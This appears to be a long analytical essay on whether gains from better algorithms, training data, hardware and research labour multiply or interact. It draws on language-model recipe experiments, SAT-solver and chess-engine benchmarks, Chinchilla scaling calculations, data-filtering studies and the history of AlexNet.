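Researchers usually measure an improvement by removing it from a finished system, and multiplying such measurements may overstate the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore scaled down the estimated gains from small changes when they reconstructed the history of language models. They had no joint test for three other improvements, so they multiplied their figure of 7.9 by published estimates of 2 for networks that use only some of their parts at a time, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text. The result, about 76, assumes that those gains multiply.

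### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, another group published an experiment that did vary the data. They chose one public recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained a model with each of the 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion pieces of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The makers of the newest, UltraFineWeb, filtered far larger web crawls with a program trained to predict which pages would help a model learn.

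The experimenters compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They didn't use prediction error because some datasets are easier to predict than others, which would have made the comparison unfair. They also trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP so that they could convert differences in score into differences in computation.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7 and six years of better data a factor of 12.0. If the gains multiplied, the newest recipe with the newest dataset would be worth a factor of about 44. The experimenters also compared the oldest pair directly with the newest, and found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year. Over six years that comes to:

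1.57⁶ ≈ 15

The ratio is 15 ÷ 44, or about 0.34. The error range for the yearly figure is 1.49 to 1.65, so the joint gain could be between 11 and 20 and the ratio between 0.25 and 0.45. These ranges don't account for errors in the separate gains.

The experimenters nevertheless concluded that recipes and data hardly interact. Their evidence was a simple model of the 49 scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

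This statistical model explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because only one model was trained for each combination. The 88% figure also averages over the whole grid, while the joint gain depends on just one combination, the newest recipe with the newest data.

Even if gains in score add perfectly, the equivalent gains in computation might not multiply. Suppose that at some compute budget a new recipe adds 3 points, a new dataset adds 6, and both together add 9. If every version loses 3 points for each tenfold cut in computation, the recipe can match the original score with a tenth of the computation, the dataset with a hundredth, and the pair with a thousandth, so the gains multiply exactly. But if the version with both improvements loses 6 points for each tenfold cut, it loses its 9-point lead after one and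 a half such cuts, and its compute-equivalent gain is 10^1.5, or about 32, instead of 1,000. Additive gains in score imply multiplicative gains in computation only if every version's score rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, at the same slope.

If the 12-fold gain from data holds for the 2019 recipe, that recipe needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with the 2025 dataset to match the oldest recipe and dataset at 10¹⁹. Switching to the 2025 recipe as well raises the total gain from 12-fold to 15-fold. At that budget, the new recipe therefore adds a factor of about 1.25 instead of 3.7, which accounts for the shortfall.

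One possible explanation, which the experimenters didn't test, is that newer recipes help less in smaller runs. Much of the work on recipes since 2019 has gone into keeping very large runs stable, which does little for small ones. The newest recipe and dataset together reach the target score at about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, where the old pair needed 10¹⁹, so the joint comparison tests the new recipe in a much smaller run than the separate comparison did. Alternatively, good data and good recipes may partly substitute for each other. Measuring the 2025 recipe on the 2019 dataset at the smaller budget would help distinguish these explanations. A gain near 1.25 would suggest that run size is responsible, and a gain near 3.7 would suggest substitution.

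Some evidence goes against the first explanation. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, a model from the middle of the period, did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets and worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP, though the experimenters suspected noise in the tests. The results might also differ at the frontier, since even their largest runs used about two million times less computation than GPT-4. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, so it may gain more from careful filtering than a large one would.

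### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

Neither experiment varied the hardware. To test hardware and software together, researchers need a field, such as automated logic, where programs from one decade can run on computers from another. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a program receives a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables and has to find values that meet them all or show that none exist.

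In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group solved, and how many at least one solver in the group solved.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
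|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |
| Old solvers pooled | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers pooled | 124 | 198 |

Fichte and colleagues mainly compared the effects of twenty years of hardware progress and twenty years of software progress, and found them roughly equal, with a slight advantage for software. Their table also covers all four combinations of old and new hardware and software, which are needed to test for an interaction. Among the best solvers, the new computer alone adds 20 solved problems and the new software alone adds 33. Together they add 122, which is 69 more than the sum of the separate gains.

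Dividing the counts as if they were gains gives a ratio of 1.44 for the best solvers:

(195 ÷ 73) ÷ (93 ÷ 73 × 106 ÷ 73) ≈ 1.44

For the pooled solvers, the ratio is 1.12. These numbers aren't compute-equivalent gains, because solving twice as many problems may take far more than twice the computation. The count also can't exceed 200, which limits the joint result. Comparing odds (solved problems divided by unsolved ones) accounts for that limit. The new computer multiplies the odds by about 1.5 and the new solver by about 2. If these factors simply multiplied, the best new solver on the new computer would solve 126 problems, but it solved 195.

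The pair with the strongest effect in the experiment was Grasp, a solver from 1996, and MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019. Grasp solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while MapleSat19 solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. Changing only the computer added three problems and changing only the solver added four, but changing both added 122. Because it is the most extreme pair, it is weak evidence about the typical case.

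Differences in programming style could explain some of this, so it helps to have a second set of results, from several generations of solver that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style and without tricks for particular hardware. His oldest method, which tries values and backs up whenever it meets a contradiction, solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. With a program that simplifies each problem before the search starts, the total was 4 on the old computer and 45 on the new one. The counts are too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but simplification clearly helped much more on the faster machine.

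The choice of problems may exaggerate the interaction. Fichte and colleagues tested several collections with a modern solver on modern hardware, looking for one it could mostly solve with some effort. That made a score near 200 likely for this combination but not for the other three combinations of solver and hardware. Their conclusion also depends on only two generations of computer. They published their raw data, so someone could use the running times to estimate how much faster each old solver would have to run to match a new one.

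### Chess programs on slower and faster machines

Chess makes that conversion easier because a tester can imitate a slower computer by giving a program less thinking time, and standard ratings measure how well it plays. In 2021, Christiano proposed a two-way experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. Testers would reduce a modern program's computation until it only just beat an old program on old hardware, then increase an old program's computation until it could compete with a modern program on modern hardware. The difference between the results would show how much of the progress came from adapting software to larger machines.

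That difference is the interaction ratio. If new hardware provides h times as many operations, its own gain is h by definition. The joint gain is h multiplied by what the new software is worth on the new hardware, so h cancels out:

interaction ratio = software gain on the new hardware ÷ software gain on the old hardware

The same formula applies to training AI models when the only effect of cheaper chips is more computation. The ratio for hardware and algorithms is then above 1 if the algorithm's gain grows with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

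Hippke (2020) has already done half of the chess experiment. *Measuring hardware overhang* took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, and reduced its computation step by step. With 68 million instructions per second, slightly fewer than the 70 million a home computer could deliver in 1994, Stockfish still played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue beat in 1997. Hippke put the newer software's advantage at two to three orders of magnitude at most, and found that it shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can do much. The formula therefore gives a ratio above 1 between very slow and moderately fast computers.

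A home computer could therefore have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if the program had existed. In that sense, home computers had a large hardware overhang in 1994. But people developed Stockfish on much faster machines, which let them test changes over huge numbers of games. Programmers with only 1994 computers might have taken far longer to find the same improvements, or never found them.

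Hippke ran the other half in 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast over the same period. If the software gain was also 32 on the older processor, the joint gain was 8 × 32, or 256, and the ratio was 1. His results were consistent across the range he tried, but he tested only fast games and assumed that longer ones would give the same answer.

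Over longer periods, the ratio seems to rise well above 1. A later comparison used Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995. A modern program could match Fritz with about a fiftieth of the computation. But almost no amount of extra computation seemed enough to bring Fritz up to modern standards, so the software gain on new hardware had no clear upper limit. The reason is that searching further brings diminishing returns. Hippke noted that doubling a program's computation can add 300 rating points when it has very little, but only about 30 after ten doublings. Once an old program gains little from each doubling, closing even a modest rating gap takes an enormous amount of computation.

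Hippke's results for Leela Chess Zero, a program that uses a neural network, show a method changing from worse to better as hardware improves. On a home computer of the late 1990s, Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating, so its gain was about one half. On modern machines, especially those with graphics chips, programs like Leela can outperform the older kind. If the gain rises from one half to anything above 1, the ratio is above 2.

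Christiano's point about adaptation affects how these ratios apply to overhangs. Fichte and colleagues suspected that MapleSat19 did badly on the old computer partly because its programmers had tuned it for modern ones. Programmers can do this only once they have the hardware. If a large stock of unused chips suddenly came into use alongside a new method, nobody would yet have tuned the method to run on them at that scale. The measured ratios for SAT and chess include the effect of years of tuning after the hardware arrived, so a sudden joint release might at first produce smaller gains than those ratios suggest.

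### All three inputs at once

For language models, the closest thing to a measurement of the combined gains is the fall in the total cost of training. *nanochat*, a small open program for training language models, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing. OpenAI's original training run, seven years earlier, would have cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. Cheaper hardware, better methods and better data all contributed to this roughly 600-fold fall.

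Byrnes, who expects a sudden jump from a new learning algorithm, divided this total into factors in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He suggested 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software that gets more out of the chips, and 8 for better data. He chose plausible numbers that would multiply to 600. Separate gains with a product of 1,200 and an interaction ratio of 0.5 would give the same total.

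Byrnes also describes how forecasters can count one gain twice. A company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers that figure to 40%. Its engineers then improve the software until the figure is back at 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms. If it had bought three times as many chips, multiplying the two gains would give 4.5, although its useful computation had grown only threefold. The ratio of actual to predicted growth would be 0.67, but the shortfall would come from the double counting, not from how chips and algorithms work together.

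A proper test would compare all eight combinations of old and new hardware, algorithms and data. At the level of GPT-2, this would be fairly cheap. Four training runs would cover the combinations of algorithms and datasets, and the experimenters could calculate the price of each run on both generations of chip. They would also have to check that the new algorithms could run on the old chips.

Nobody has published such a test for the largest models. A developer would have to spend a frontier-sized budget on methods and data it knows are obsolete, for instance by training an LSTM on OpenWebText with as much compute as was used to train GPT-4. Estimates of how the inputs combine at that scale therefore have to rely on scaling laws fitted to much smaller runs.

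## Inputs that are worth little without each other

Scaling laws let researchers estimate the results of training runs that nobody has made. The best-known one for language models is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues use it in this form:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Like the equation of Ho and colleagues, this one predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and its training text D, here counted in tokens (words or parts of words). The 1.69 is the error that no amount of training would remove. The avoidable error is the sum of the second term, which comes from the model's limited size, and the third, which comes from limited data.

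### Ten times the parameters and ten times the data

Suppose a laboratory has 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. The law gives the lowest error at about 4.1 billion parameters and 244 billion tokens.

To express an improvement on this model as computation, we can ask how much a laboratory would need to reach the same error with the best balance of size and data. In balanced runs the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.154, which gives:

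gain in equivalent computation = (old avoidable error ÷ new avoidable error)^6.51

The table applies this formula to larger models and datasets. The figures are this text's own calculation from the law.

| Change | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Avoidable error | Gain in equivalent computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.266 | 0.485 | 1 |
| 10 times the parameters | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.366 | 6.2 |
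| 10 times the data | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.359 | 7.1 |
| Both | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.240 | 98 |
| 100 times the parameters | 0.046 | 0.266 | 0.312 | 18 |
| 100 times the data | 0.219 | 0.073 | 0.292 | 27 |
| Both | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.119 | 9,400 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 0 | 0.266 | 0.266 | 50 |

If the gains from the separate tenfold increases multiplied, the joint gain would be 6.2 × 7.1, or about 45. It is 98, so the interaction ratio is 2.2. For the hundredfold increases, the product is about 480 and the joint gain is 9,400, a ratio of about 20.

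This is because each input reduces only its own part of the error. Ten times as much data reduces the error by 0.126 whatever the size of the model. That is about a quarter of the avoidable error for the original model and about a third for a model ten times as large, which has less avoidable error left. The extra data is therefore worth a factor of 7.1 alone and about 16 after the model has grown.

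A laboratory that multiplies both inputs by ten performs 100 times as many operations and gets 98 times the equivalent computation. If it multiplies only one input by ten, it performs ten times as many operations and gets 6.2 or 7.1 times the equivalent computation, depending on which input it grows. The ratio is high because growing one input alone wastes computation, and growing both avoids that waste without adding a bonus.

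The gains are also less dramatic than they look. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a model's error takes roughly 90 times as much computation under Chinchilla scaling, so a factor of 98 slightly more than halves the avoidable error. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the difference between 45 and 98 equals three or four months of ordinary progress, and the difference between 480 and 9,400 equals about 13 months.

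The size of the interaction also depends on what people measure. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI coding agents, one who wants fewer mistakes in tasks of a fixed length and one who wants the longest task that an agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. They show that the failure rate on a fixed task is roughly proportional to the avoidable error, as long as failures are rare. If the original model fails 10% of the time, ten times the parameters would cut this to 7.5%, ten times the data to 7.4%, and both to 4.9%, so the two improvements add for the first engineer. For the second, the task length grows 1.32-fold, 1.35-fold and 2.02-fold, so the ratio of the combined growth to the product of the separate growths is 1.13. The ratio of 2.2 applies only when people measure equivalent computation.

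### Chips without text, and text without chips

A hardware overhang doesn't correspond exactly to more parameters, or a data overhang to more tokens, because training on each additional token takes computation. Suppose the laboratory has already used all its text and obtains 100 times as much computing power. If it trains on each token only once, it can use the new power only to train a larger model, for a gain of 18 in the table. If instead it obtains ten times as much text and no new chips, the law gives no gain (a factor of 1), because the laboratory was already training on as much text as its computing power allowed. With both, it can train a model ten times as large on ten times the text, for a gain of 98. The interaction ratio is 98 ÷ (18 × 1), or about 5.5.

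People who expect jumps have something like this in mind. The new text would look worthless if tested on the old chips, and the new chips would deliver less than a fifth of the joint gain if tested on the old text. But the effect requires text to be scarce. If the laboratory already had spare text, chips alone would deliver almost all of the gain, because the laboratory could use the data overhang as soon as it had enough chips to process it.

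*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses a formula with a similar ceiling, in which a classifier's accuracy is a computation factor times a data factor, each between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, the central estimates are 0.71 for computation and 0.86 for data, which give an accuracy of 61%. With AlexNet's dataset and 2012 methods, unlimited computation could therefore raise accuracy to at most 86%. Given the uncertainty in the data factor, this ceiling could be anywhere from 77% to 91%.

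When inputs interact like this, there is no unique way to divide the credit for an improvement among them. In the Chinchilla example, the data is worth 7.1 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second. The computer vision researchers therefore averaged the credit each input received over every order in which computation, data and algorithms could have improved.

### Methods that gain from larger runs

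The Chinchilla law describes a single method. Gundlach and colleagues studied how the value of a method changes with computation. They fitted each network design with a separate law in which the avoidable error is proportional to 1 ÷ (computation)^α. The exponent α was 0.093 for a current Transformer and 0.067 for the older LSTM.

The difference looks small, but it builds up. To reduce the avoidable error from 3.4 to 2.5, a laboratory needs this much more computation:

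- **Transformer:** (3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1 ÷ 0.093), or about 27 times as much
- **LSTM:** (3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1 ÷ 0.067), or almost 100 times as much

The Transformer's advantage should therefore grow about 3.6-fold between those two levels. Gundlach and colleagues measured advantages of 7.9 and 29, a 3.7-fold increase. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation multiplies the advantage by about 1.9.

At the amount of computation typical of leading models in 2017, the estimated advantage of switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer was a factor of about 77. Other researchers had estimated 60, or between 20 and 50, at similar scales. By 2023, leading models used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much computation, and the extrapolated advantage was a factor of 352. The formula used for the chess experiments gives an interaction ratio of at least 352 ÷ 77, or about 4.6, which is equivalent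 to about seven months of progress at today's pace.

Most other changes didn't behave this way. A Transformer with the design choices of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the current design's 0.093, and changing the training procedure also made little difference to the exponent. Scale-dependent methods may therefore be rare, even though they account for most of the total gain. Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each token, may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues treated their gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grew with computation, but they disagree widely about its size.

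### A correction that mattered more each year

Another scale-dependent improvement changed only how laboratories divided their computation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised them to spend most of any additional computation on larger models and relatively little on data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the earlier mistake to the small models Kaplan's team had used, the parameters they had left out of their count, and a fixed setting for the start of training.

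Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both recommendations. At the budget used above, 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 35 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives 4.1 billion parameters and 244 billion tokens. We calculate that correcting the balance between parameters and data is worth a factor of 2.9 at that budget and 14 at a budget 100 times as large, so the interaction ratio between the correction and the additional computation is about 5. The gain grows because a laboratory that follows Kaplan's rule falls further short of the data it needs as computation increases.

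The correction also shows how a new method can release a data overhang. A laboratory that followed Kaplan's rule at this budget would have had no use for more than 35 billion tokens. Once it knew the right balance, it would have wanted seven times as much text. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that they don't know which rule most developers followed, so the calculation shows how much the correction could have helped, not how much it helped any particular model.

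### How far the extrapolation can go

Gundlach and colleagues multiply a 352-fold gain from the early Transformer by 3.7 for the corrected balance and 2.6 for improvements that don't depend on scale, for a total of about 3,360. In the first version of their paper, the total was 6,930. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold software gain for roughly the same period.

The total is very uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the trend by roughly five orders of magnitude. When they made the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents 25% smaller or larger, but held the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't hold that result fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but those extremes come partly from curves that no longer match the measurements.

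The exponents may also reflect how well the researchers tuned each design. People have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. An independent 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, which supports the direction of the result. But several other comparisons of designs and training procedures found little change in the exponent.

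The result also depends on the reference method. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, even though the method stays the same. The same series shows no progress when measured against ordinary Transformers, using the constant factor of 2. Forethought illustrates the role of computation with figures higher than those in the current version. It reports that algorithms gained a factor of 21,400 from 2017 to 2025 if training runs grew as they really did, and 155 if every run stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

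### When a better algorithm does nothing yet

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of scale dependence. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. They consider this alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, further improvements do nothing until the laboratory gets more computation. If T stays fixed, capability cannot exceed T².

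The table shows the gain from multiplying A, T or both by ten, from three invented starting points.

| Starting point | Better algorithms alone | More computation alone | Both | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, T = 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A = 10, T = 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| A = 1,000, T = 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the first row, algorithms and computation are evenly matched. Better algorithms don't raise capability alone, but they raise it 10-fold when the laboratory also has more computation. In the second row, the laboratory has a hardware overhang, and the gains multiply exactly. In the third row, it has an algorithm overhang because it already knows methods it can't use without more computation. Ten times as much computation raises its capability 100-fold.

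In the last row, the chips correspond to Yudkowsky's missing piece. The row also shows how a measured interaction ratio can mislead, because the ratio is 1 even though the computation would be worth much less without the idle methods.

Cunningham and colleagues offer this model as an illustration and didn't fit it to data. In the model, if algorithms are good enough, each tenfold increase in computation makes the algorithms' contribution ten times as large, whereas the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew only about 1.9-fold. The model also allows no benefit from a poorly matched method, although such a method may give some.

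### Filters that help small runs and hurt large ones

Some improvements lose value as computation grows. Developers usually filter web text before training, removing pages that look repetitive, badly written or uninformative. This helps when computation is limited, because the model trains on better text, but with a lot of computation it leaves too little text to train on.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* showed this for collections of images with captions.

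In a 2024 study, researchers ranked image-caption pairs by how well the caption matched the image, then trained models on different shares of the collection. At the smallest training budget, keeping the best 10–20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. As they raised the budget up to 20-fold, the advantage of the strictest filter faded quickly because training repeated the same few pairs.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether large enough training runs need any data filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the sample and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, and measured the models' error on three collections of cleaner text.

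The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computation and the best with the most computation. This change required both a large model and long training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, but a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of overtaking its results on four of them. Even documents with randomly ordered words eventually helped the larger models, perhaps because a scrambled sentence still shows which words occur together.

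Repetition explains much of this. A run of 11 billion tokens repeats the unfiltered sample about 16 times and the most strictly filtered version nearly 800 times. A developer who still has fresh, good text doesn't need to repeat it so often. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for their full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might beat using one standard filter once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 50,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. They extrapolated this threshold from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

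Filtering and computation are therefore partial substitutes. If a filter is worth a factor of 3 in a small run and 0.8 in a very large one (both figures are invented), the interaction ratio is 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27. Multiplying the small-run gain by the growth in computation would overestimate the joint gain almost fourfold. The 12-fold gain from newer datasets in the experiment with seven recipes and seven datasets also came from small runs, so it may not carry over to the largest ones.

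### Making a fixed archive go further

Laboratories can also use compute to get more out of the text they have. The simplest way is to train on it several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues added repetition to the Chinchilla scaling law and found diminishing returns after about four passes. In their formula, more passes always reduce the error, if only slightly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that too many passes over the same text do harm. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. After enough passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to memorise its training text and became worse at predicting new text. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each. With the usual methods,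 more chips would have been nearly useless to a laboratory limited to this much data.

Two changes of method made the additional computation useful again:

1. **Stronger weight decay.** This setting pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models were consistently better, and the error approached 3.43 as the number of parameters grew.
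2. **Ensembles.** The researchers trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the 3.43 that a single model could approach at any size. With settings chosen for large ensembles, the limit fell to 3.27.

Kim and colleagues estimated that they could match the usual recipe with 5.17 times less data by using larger models and larger ensembles together. The user doesn't have to run all the models afterwards, since a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

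These methods would raise the ceiling in the Chinchilla example, where unlimited parameters were worth at most a factor of 50 because the error from limited data remained. If better methods made the same text as useful as 5.17 times as much text, that error would fall from 0.266 to 0.168, and the ceiling would rise to about 1,000. This calculation is rough because it applies a result from 200 million tokens to a dataset more than 1,000 times as large, though Kim and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that the saving persists with more data.

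Ensembles are therefore a substitute for data and a complement to computation. They are valuable when chips are abundant and text is scarce, because training many models on the same text takes many chips, and a laboratory with plenty of fresh text has better uses for its chips. This situation may become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that training computation grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3%.

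### Researchers and their experiments

All these results concern the inputs to a training run. The research that produces new algorithms has its own inputs, mainly researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development computation for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used changes in the relative price of labour and experimental computation to try to estimate whether the two are substitutes or complements in AI research. If laboratories switch readily to whichever input becomes cheaper, the inputs are probably substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether researchers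 need larger experiments as final training runs grow.

How easily research labour and computation substitute for each other determines how much a sudden supply of labour, for instance from AI systems that can do research, would speed up the search for algorithms. Suppose the two matter equally, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. If more of one is useless without more of the other, doubling one alone adds nothing, and the interaction ratio is 2. If they are perfect substitutes, doubling either one multiplies the rate by 1.5, and the ratio is 2 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 0.89. In the intermediate case where the elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling either one multiplies the rate by 1.41, so the gains multiply exactly and the ratio is 1.

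Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of labour and computation, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. The ratio could be calculated from these three answers, but it would be based on the managers' estimates.

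## AlexNet and image recognition in 2012

AlexNet is the usual example of a breakthrough that combined all three inputs. By 2012, Fei-Fei Li's team had collected more than a million labelled photographs, Nvidia had made its gaming cards programmable for other work, and three researchers in Toronto had a neural network that could use both. In the common account, which A History of AI's *ImageNet test images* follows, these conditions came together for the first time that year, but the main method was over twenty years old by then, and similar networks had already won smaller contests.

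### The results of the contest

Entrants to the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories and then used them to label new photographs. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs where all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winners up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds the 2015 winner.

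| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction from the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, and AlexNet trained only on the competition's data beat it by almost ten points. The 15.3% often quoted for AlexNet comes from a version that was also trained on photographs from the rest of ImageNet.

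Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that they trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold for gaming. One such network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five reduced it to 16.4%. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* puts AlexNet's training computation at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 40 million times less than the estimate for GPT-4.

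### How long each input had waited

The table dates each input by its first availability.

| Input | Available from | Wait until 2012 | Main uses in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, a way to calculate how each connection in a network affects its error | 1986 | 26 years | Small networks |
| Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image | 1989 | 23 years | Reading handwritten digits |
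| Graphics cards open to general programming | 2007 | 5 years | Games, scientific computing, some neural networks |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3 years | Older methods of image recognition |
| ReLU, a simple unit that outputs zero for any negative input | 2010 | 2 years | Smaller networks |
| Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training | 2012 | None | None |

Researchers had published versions of backpropagation and convolutional networks even earlier, so the first two waits could be longer. In a later edition of their paper, Krizhevsky and his co-authors attributed the delay to deep networks needing far more labelled data and computation than were available in the 1980s. That fits Yudkowsky's argument about a missing piece, except that here the algorithm came first and the missing pieces were hardware and data.

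These dates are too far apart for a convergence within five years if backpropagation counts as the method, but they fit easily if ReLU does. The older date seems fairer, because ReLU mainly saved computation that faster graphics cards could have supplied instead. Dropout is harder to discount, since AlexNet memorised too much of its training set without it. A smaller network might have memorised less and still beaten the older methods, but nobody entered one in the competition.

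The last-arrival effect also makes ImageNet look especially timely, since it was the last major ingredient apart from refinements to the network.

### Networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

Most of these stocks were already at least partly in use. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues ran a convolutional network on a graphics card about four times as fast as on an ordinary processor. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues used graphics cards to train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had. Dan Ciresan and colleagues got excellent results on handwritten digits in 2010, and by 2011 their convolutional networks ran up to 60 times as fast on graphics cards as on ordinary processors.

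Between May 2011 and September 2012, the Swiss group's networks won four image contests, including a traffic sign contest in which they outperformed people. The group was already using GTX 580 cards. Krizhevsky had also released code for running convolutions on graphics cards by May 2010, and had tried it on small images.

This is close to what Christiano's argument about weaker versions predicts. The 2012 jump would have looked sudden to someone who followed only the ImageNet contest, but anyone following the smaller contests would have seen the same kind of network succeed at one task after another.

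The graphics cards still mattered a great deal. If ordinary processors were 60 times slower, training AlexNet would have taken ten months to a year instead of five to six days, and few researchers would wait that long for one result. Even on newer cards, training a network of this size on full-size images took several days, so *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) used smaller images.

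### What each input contributed

The contest gives some evidence on this because other entrants from 2010 to 2012 had about as many photographs as AlexNet. Most described each image with hand-designed measures of edges and textures and passed these to a fairly simple classifier. The best of them had an error of 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, so the data wasn't enough with these methods.

Graphics cards didn't bring the older methods up to AlexNet's level either. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team used a graphics card to train an older kind of classifier for a companion contest, where programs also had to locate the object. The team won with an error of 42.5%, and AlexNet won the same contest the next year with 34.2%. Ciresan's results show what the newer networks could do on graphics cards with smaller datasets. But these results come from different tasks, so we can't use them to calculate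 an interaction ratio. Nobody at the time trained a network like AlexNet on ImageNet without graphics cards.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors also measured the effect of some of their own choices:

| Choice | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Two cards and a network with twice as many filters, instead of one card | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Normalizing the outputs of neighbouring filters | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
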